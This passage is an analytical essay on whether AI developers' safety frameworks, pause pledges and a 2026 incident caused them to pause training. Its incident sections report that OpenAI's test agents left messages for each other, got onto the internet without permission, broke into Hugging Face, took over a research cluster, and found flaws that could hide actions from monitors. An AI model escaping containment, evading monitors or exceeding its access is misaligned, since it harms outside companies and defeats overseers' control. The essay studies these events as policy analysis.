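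These statements are good evidence that the commitments played a part, but much weaker evidence that they were necessary. A company that had already decided to write a framework would still mention that it had promised two governments it would do so. When Amazon signed, it said the commitments were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). If that was true, Amazon may have been planning a framework anyway, but companies often describe a new obligation as something they had always wanted. A draft or an email from before the summit would be better evidence, but none is public.

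### Laws, imitation and customers

Legislation, the most obvious rival explanation, came too late to account for the frameworks of February 2025. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the new law's effective date as 1 January 2026. Companies could see that regulation was likely, and some may have prepared for it, but European rules due in August gave them no particular reason to publish in the first days of February.

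The answer changes if the outcome is having any framework by mid-2026. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Both would therefore probably have published frameworks by January 2026 even without the Seoul commitments, which makes the law a substitute event for them.

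This assumes that California would have passed the law anyway, which seems fairly safe. Before Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already provided examples for such a law to follow. California's legislators had also introduced the vetoed bill in February 2024, and it too required written safety protocols. Still, the law might not have passed without Seoul, because legislators found it easier to require a type of document that many companies already published.

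European law is a weaker substitute. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework but does not require them to publish it in full. Mistral signed the code and still has no public framework.

Customers may also have wanted reassurance, particularly businesses that build products on another company's model. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia concentrate on risks in particular uses. Cohere's framework covers malware, insecure code and discriminatory results, which a corporate buyer is more likely to worry about than about a pandemic. Such demand could explain what Cohere wrote about, but it explains the date no better than the law does.

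There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the Seoul commitments were necessary for most of the seven companies to publish by the deadline, and we can be fairly confident in this judgement. The chance that they were necessary for Meta and Microsoft to have a framework by mid-2026 is closer to 25 per cent. For Cohere, G42 and Naver, which California's law probably does not cover, it is perhaps 60 per cent. Finding drafts of the frameworks from before May 2024 would lower all these figures. Finding several comparable developers that neither signed nor published would raise them, provided they were not all in one country.

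### Publishing a framework and acting on it

A framework might make little difference to what a developer does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate". When a company leaves itself that much discretion, nobody can say what would count as breaking its promise, let alone whether the promise affected a decision.

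Part of the shortfall is non-compliance. All the signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but METR found that four of the twelve frameworks, those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, had no conditions for halting development. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded shortly after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not kept the promise in full.

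The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades give a rough indication of behaviour, since they cover the tests that developers carry out, not what they promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The four developers without a published framework all failed. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and the other two had not, so signing without publishing a framework was not associated with a better grade.

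Developers with frameworks therefore tend to test their models more thoroughly, but the frameworks may not be the reason. The three developers with the best grades adopted their frameworks before Seoul and have large safety teams, which would probably have produced both the frameworks and the tests. The graders also knew which companies had frameworks, and may have graded them more generously. There may be a 20 to 30 per cent chance that the Seoul commitments were necessary for a substantial improvement in testing at the companies that published frameworks because of them. This estimate is little more than a guess, and test records from before and after February 2025 could easily overturn it.

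### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A commitment by a single developer is easier to trace to a particular decision. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of a type that METR proposed that year. It linked levels of dangerous capability to protections Anthropic would have to put in place. One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

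On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had linked to that threshold. These included filters to stop the model from helping with such weapons, and tighter security to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out.

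We can test whether the policy was necessary for these protections by making the smallest change to history that removes it. In this version, Anthropic decides in 2023 not to publish a policy but otherwise remains the same company. Its founders still fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and its staff still test models for dangerous knowledge. Imagining an Anthropic that cared little about safety would be a far larger change, and would show the importance of the company's outlook rather than its promise.

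Some evidence supports the claim. In early 2025, Anthropic published research on the kind of filter it later used, and presented it as a way to release more capable models while keeping to its policy. Anthropic had therefore linked the filters to the policy before anyone outside the company knew that Claude Opus 4 would need them. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered some kinds of theft by insiders. Critics reasonably saw this as a weakening, but it also suggests that Anthropic felt bound by the policy, since a company that expected to ignore its policy would have had little reason to amend it.

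The behaviour of other developers counts against the claim. In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. When it released o3 and o4-mini that April, a month before Claude Opus 4, it added a monitor to block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. In July it applied stronger protections to ChatGPT agent, again as a precaution, without firm proof that the system was dangerous enough to need them. Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons. Three developers reached similar conclusions within a few months, apparently because their models were improving at a similar rate. Anthropic would therefore have faced the same test results without its policy.

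OpenAI and Google, however, also had policies, with thresholds much like Anthropic's. Both adopted them after Anthropic published its policy, so their precautions in 2025 may be partly an effect of it. If so, we can't use those precautions to infer what would have happened without Anthropic's policy. But METR was recommending such policies to the whole industry. If Anthropic had declined to adopt one, OpenAI might have published the first a few months later, and Anthropic might have followed.

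Whether the policy was necessary depends on which part of the decision is being explained. There is only about a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic needed the policy in order to have any special protection against biological misuse by the end of 2025, and the comparison with OpenAI justifies moderate confidence in that estimate. There is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic needed it in order to apply filters and tighter security together, on the day of release, before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous enough to require them. It is harder to judge whether the policy was necessary for tighter security alone, because developers publish so little about their security.

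Internal records from early 2025 could change these estimates. The policy would look more important if they showed that managers had wanted to release Claude Opus 4 sooner and delayed because the protections were not ready, and less important if they showed that engineers had planned the same filters before September 2023 or that the company's largest customers had demanded them.

### Pauses without a pause pledge

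Anthropic originally promised in its policy to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

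The removal is some evidence that the pledge mattered, because Anthropic had a stronger reason to drop it if it expected that keeping the pledge would hurt its business. But the removal also shows that Anthropic could drop the pledge before having to choose between safety and keeping up with rivals. A promise is unlikely to be necessary for a pause if the company can withdraw it when pausing would hurt its business.

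Developers paused some training anyway later in 2026. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic's pause shows that a developer can pause without having promised to. OpenAI's is a less clear example, because its policy still required safeguards during development for models that reached its highest threshold.

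Neither of the 2026 pauses shows that the old pledge would have been unnecessary in a different case. Suppose Anthropic had found in 2025 that it could not make a new model safe, and had stopped training it without an alarming incident and with a rival close behind. The pledge might have been necessary for that pause. The 2026 pauses were short and partial, and they followed alarming incidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would stop without such an incident while a rival was close behind.

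Anthropic announced no pause under the pledge while it was in force, so there is no known pause that the pledge could have been necessary for. The pledge may still have given managers a reason to finish the protections for Claude Opus 4 early enough to avoid a pause. The chance that the pledge itself, as distinct from the rest of the policy, was necessary for those protections is perhaps 15 per cent, with low confidence. A record of Anthropic's managers moving staff or computing power to safety work because they feared having to pause would raise that estimate considerably.

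## Testing whether an incident changed AI developers' behaviour

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. It had delayed GPT-2 in 2019 and later GPT-4, but *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* (mtslive) points out that those decisions delayed releases, not training.

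Any of three other things might have led OpenAI to pause without the attack, though most people who read the news in that order would conclude that the attack was the cause. OpenAI also said it paused because Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company's agents had been getting out of their test environments since May, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had just signed a letter about slowing down.

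### What OpenAI paused, and when

The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it extended its monitoring and made its research environments more secure. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

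OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates up to 21 July. The later dates come from OpenAI's other announcements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload a shared server, then repairs the server and resumes its tests |
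| 8 July | Agents find a new way onto the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have taken control of one of its own research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents with Hugging Face and shuts down the service that runs models' code during training |
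| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| Late July | Employees publish their letter |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's announcements do not give the start date of the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the attack and says that smaller-scale training followed under stricter controls. The 18 August announcement describes the pause in the past tense but says that the largest run "remains on hold". If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August.

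The claim to test is therefore that OpenAI would not have suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks before 18 August if the agents had stayed isolated in July. Instead, it would have kept training while it repaired its security.

### Two ways to remove the attack

The agents got out through a server that supplied software packages to the test environments. In the first rewrite, when engineers rebuild this server on 8 July, they cut it off from the internet and the rest of OpenAI's network, and load the packages by hand. This is a modest change, since they were already tightening access to the server and OpenAI required stronger isolation within weeks of the attack. Closing a single security hole would be an even smaller change, but it probably wouldn't have contained the agents, because they had found several ways out since May.

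The leaders who handled the investigation of 5 July did not understand what another team had seen in late May. A counterfactual could correct this failure instead, by supposing that somebody told them. It would pass Levy's test for neglected options, because the information went astray inside the company. But it couldn't isolate the effect of the attack, because it would change what OpenAI knew as well as what its agents did, and leaders who understood the problem in early July might have paused training themselves.

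The second rewrite removes much less. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Suppose their owners had cancelled them the day before, and the agents had never got into Hugging Face. The agents would still have reached the internet and broken into an application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as they did on 9 July. They would probably also have taken over OpenAI's research cluster, since OpenAI describes that as a separate series of events.

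OpenAI would then have discovered the agents anyway, because the alert of 19 July concerned its own systems. It began stopping test runs that day, before it knew of the link to Hugging Face. The second rewrite therefore tests how much the attack on this particular company mattered. The first rewrite removes the whole escape, which is what people usually mean by "the Hugging Face incident".

### Astra's hacking ability

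Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework first published in 2023, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had taken no part in the attack.

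If the two-week pause began by 4 August, this conclusion came too late to have caused it. OpenAI based the conclusion on tests from "the past few days", so even the first results probably came after the pause began. Managers may have had an informal idea of Astra's abilities in July, but there is no public evidence that they stopped training because of it.

The effects on training were also different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the shutdown of 20 July. In the week after 7 August, researchers who could not work on Astra moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing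 power, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

Astra is therefore a poor explanation for the pause that happened, but it might have caused another one a little later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Without the attack, this slowdown might have happened sooner, because most of the computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new security measures.

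OpenAI might also have been less strict without the attack. It restricted Astra less than three weeks after discovering what its other agents had done, when its engineers were already building more secure environments. Developers can also change policies that become inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A reasonable guess is a 70 per cent chance that, without the attack, OpenAI would have paused a substantial part of Astra's training by the end of October.

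### Earlier warnings

The events of 5 July are the closest available comparison. The company, the server and the agents' methods were much the same as two weeks later, but OpenAI did not pause its training. Its security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

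This resembles the case of the council that votes against traffic lights shortly before a fatal crash. OpenAI had a chance to pause and did not take it, so something must have changed by 20 July. This also suggests the company would have continued training if the rebuilt server had contained the agents.

But the comparison is less helpful than a council vote, because the people in charge on 5 July never considered and rejected a pause knowing the facts. They did not know how extensively the agents were communicating or what the agents' internet access meant. By 20 July they knew both, and that agents had attacked outside companies and controlled one of OpenAI's clusters. Hugging Face had also made the intrusion public. Comparing the two dates can't show which of these differences mattered.

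The warnings therefore support the claim under the first rewrite, which removes all the discoveries of 19 and 20 July. They provide much less evidence about the second, which leaves most of those discoveries in place.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result.

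The letter is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first pause, because the company shut down its training service on 20 July, about a week before the letter. The signatories also asked for something other than such a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. A company could therefore endorse the letter without pausing anything.

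Even if the letter contributed, it would not be an explanation independent of the attack, because Fortune says that the summer's incidents prompted it. An analyst who removes the attack but keeps the letter could be repeating the mistake Lebow found in Harvey's book on Iraq, which removed a cause but kept one of its effects. Without the attack, the other incidents might still have prompted a similar letter, and on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. But the letter would probably have come later or attracted fewer signatures.

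The letter may have had more influence on how OpenAI described what it had done. The August announcement said the company was "pacing" its development, and Forlini noticed that this echoed the letter. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's language, so the word may have come from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI said about its reasons

Altman had said by 30 July that the attack forced OpenAI to pause training. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that he would say this if the attack was the reason for the pause, and a 5 per cent chance if the reason was something else, such as Astra. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, his statement raises the probability that the attack was the reason from 50 to 92 per cent.

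However, it is unclear which pause Altman meant. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, reports that OpenAI had paused training "on that model", meaning the escaped model. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a summary of the same interview, says only that training stopped immediately. OpenAI locked away the escaped model's weights and had never intended to release it, so stopping work on it would not count as part of the two-week pause. If Altman meant only that model, his remark is much weaker evidence.

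By 18 August, OpenAI was giving two reasons for its new safeguards, the attack and Astra. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) similarly reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. These statements were about the safeguards, so they do not contradict Altman's earlier remark about why training stopped.

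OpenAI had an interest in each explanation of the pause. Attributing it to rising capabilities suggested foresight, whereas attributing it to an attack by the company's own agents suggested a loss of control. The incentives changed in September because OpenAI was about to release Astra, which made it useful to discuss the attack separately from rising capabilities. Both *Path to Astra* and *Research acceleration* link the two-week pause to the attack alone. Either explanation is therefore weak evidence of why OpenAI paused.

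The dated actions deserve more weight. It would be risky for OpenAI to invent a shutdown or a fall in computing power, because hundreds of employees could recognise the claim as false. But these details also come from OpenAI, and outsiders have not confirmed them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a review of the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The review therefore does not cover the halt in training, which came a week later.

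The reported burden of the pause and the timing of its announcement make a pure publicity exercise less likely, though a cynic might still suspect that the pause was mainly for publicity or an excuse for disappointing business results. OpenAI says that the security work was very expensive and caused delays, and that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also didn't announce the pause properly until it was over, and it would have had little reason to wait if it wanted credit for pausing.

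### Whether another incident would have taken its place

If the agents had stayed isolated in July, they would still have had the habits that led to the attack, so a later escape would probably still have happened. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The run had rewarded some of this behaviour.

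Later events support this. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, even though the company had spent two months strengthening its security. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

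About ten weeks passed between the July escape and the next known one, in September. If escapes came at random, on average once every ten weeks, the chance of at least one between 8 July and the end of October would be about 80 per cent. A single gap is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, and the next escape might have come sooner without the tighter security of August. Another escape would not necessarily have led to a pause, because OpenAI had responded to the trouble of 5 July with repairs and might have done the same again unless the agents harmed someone outside the company. If the chance of a pause after another escape was 45 per cent, the chance that an escape would happen and lead to a pause was about 36 per cent.

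Incidents at other companies are weaker substitutes. Anthropic discovered that its models had breached real systems during tests, but Axios reports that the discovery came after OpenAI's disclosure. The order alone doesn't prove that Anthropic looked because of the news, though that is the obvious explanation. Without the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's breaches would still have happened, but they might have stayed unknown for months. Because of the spillover problem, an analyst can't remove OpenAI's attack and assume that Anthropic would have disclosed its breaches on the same date.

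Meta reported similar escapes, and in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's tests are a more promising substitute than Anthropic's search, because outside testers can find problems that a developer has not looked for.

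Even so, OpenAI would have had to stop its training because of somebody else's accident. Anthropic's first reaction to OpenAI's troubles suggests that this is uncommon. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Fortune described a pause at Anthropic too, which followed breaches by Anthropic's own models.

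### Whether similar incidents led to similar action

If agents' escapes generally lead developers to pause, it is easier to believe that this one did. The responses so far have varied.

| Incident | Known harm to outsiders at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | None | Leaders did not learn how serious it was |
| OpenAI, 5 July | None | Repairs, after which tests resumed |
| OpenAI, 19–20 July | Agents had broken into outside companies' systems | Two-week training pause, with a longer hold on the largest run |
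| Anthropic, disclosed after OpenAI's attack | Models had breached real systems | Several weeks without its riskier training environments |
| OpenAI, September | None reported | 11-day pause in training and internal use of its most capable models |

The first four rows suggest that developers pause when their agents harm outsiders and otherwise repair the fault and carry on. Meta could be an exception. It reported escapes, but Fortune's early September article on the summer's training pauses named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta didn't pause, an escape was not enough to cause a pause, although Meta's escapes may also have done less harm.

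Anthropic's pause probably isn't independent support for the rule. By the time Anthropic announced it, OpenAI had already set an example, employees of both companies had signed the letter, and, according to Fortune, the two were competing to look more attentive to safety. If Anthropic had been the first to discover such a problem, it might have responded to the same breaches with repairs instead of a pause. The pause lasted several weeks, so it may already have begun when the company was saying that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That is another reason to be careful with developers' own explanations.

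OpenAI's second pause is an exception to this rule. The September escape was much smaller than the July attack, but OpenAI responded more broadly, stopping internal use of its most capable models as well as their training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably a typo for 20 September, since the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

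The July attack changed how OpenAI responds to escapes, so the second pause is only limited evidence that the company pauses after any escape and would have paused in the summer even if nobody outside had suffered. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a serious alert must stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also had recent experience of pausing and knew what it would lose by doing so. OpenAI as it was on 5 July, without those rules or that experience, is a better guide to what it would have done without the attack.

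If that is right, the attack may have mattered more for the second pause than for any other outcome. Without it, OpenAI might well have treated the September escape as a configuration error, corrected it and continued. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the second pause led OpenAI to move frontier training and testing into offline environments. The company could have done this in July, but apparently needed two escapes to decide on it.

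### Was the attack necessary?

The answer depends on whether the outcome is a pause of any kind, a pause at that date, or a pause in that form.

OpenAI would have paused in some form if it had suspended a substantial part of its reinforcement learning for safety reasons by the end of October. Without the attack, there was about a 70 per cent chance that Astra would have led to such a pause and a 36 per cent chance that another escape would have. If the two were independent, the chance that neither would have done so is 0.3 × 0.64, or 19 per cent. They are not quite independent, because a company reluctant to pause for one reason would probably have been reluctant to pause for the other. Allowing for this, the estimated probability that the attack was necessary for OpenAI to pause at all rises to perhaps 25 per cent.

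Without the attack, OpenAI would almost certainly not have paused training when it did. It had no other known reason to stop in late July or the first days of August, and it had chosen repairs over a pause only two weeks earlier. It is a little less certain that the attack was necessary for a general pause across the latest models. Concern about Astra would probably not have produced one, since it led OpenAI to restrict one model and use most of the computing power elsewhere, but another serious escape could have.

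The table gives these estimates for both rewrites.

| Outcome | Chance the incident was necessary, if the test had stayed isolated | Chance the attack was necessary, if only Hugging Face had escaped harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any substantial safety pause by the end of October | 25% | 10% |
| A pause that began before 7 August | 95% | 30% |
| A pause of about two weeks across the latest models by the end of October | 80% | 40% |

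The figures in the last column are lower because OpenAI would still have found its agents in control of a research cluster. *Research acceleration* says that the shutdown of 20 July came after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and doesn't mention Hugging Face at that point. But if no victim had already gone public, OpenAI could more easily have dealt with the problem quietly and resumed training within days. These estimates are very uncertain.

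The date estimate is the most secure in the table, but it could still be wrong if OpenAI published a start date after 6 August. Messages between managers from 19 to 21 July would help most with the last column, especially if they showed whether anyone ordered the training shutdown before hearing about Hugging Face. Security plans for Astra from June would help with the first row. The attack would look even less necessary for some kind of pause if OpenAI had already scheduled a halt in Astra's training for August, and much more necessary if managers had been preparing to relax the framework's requirements.
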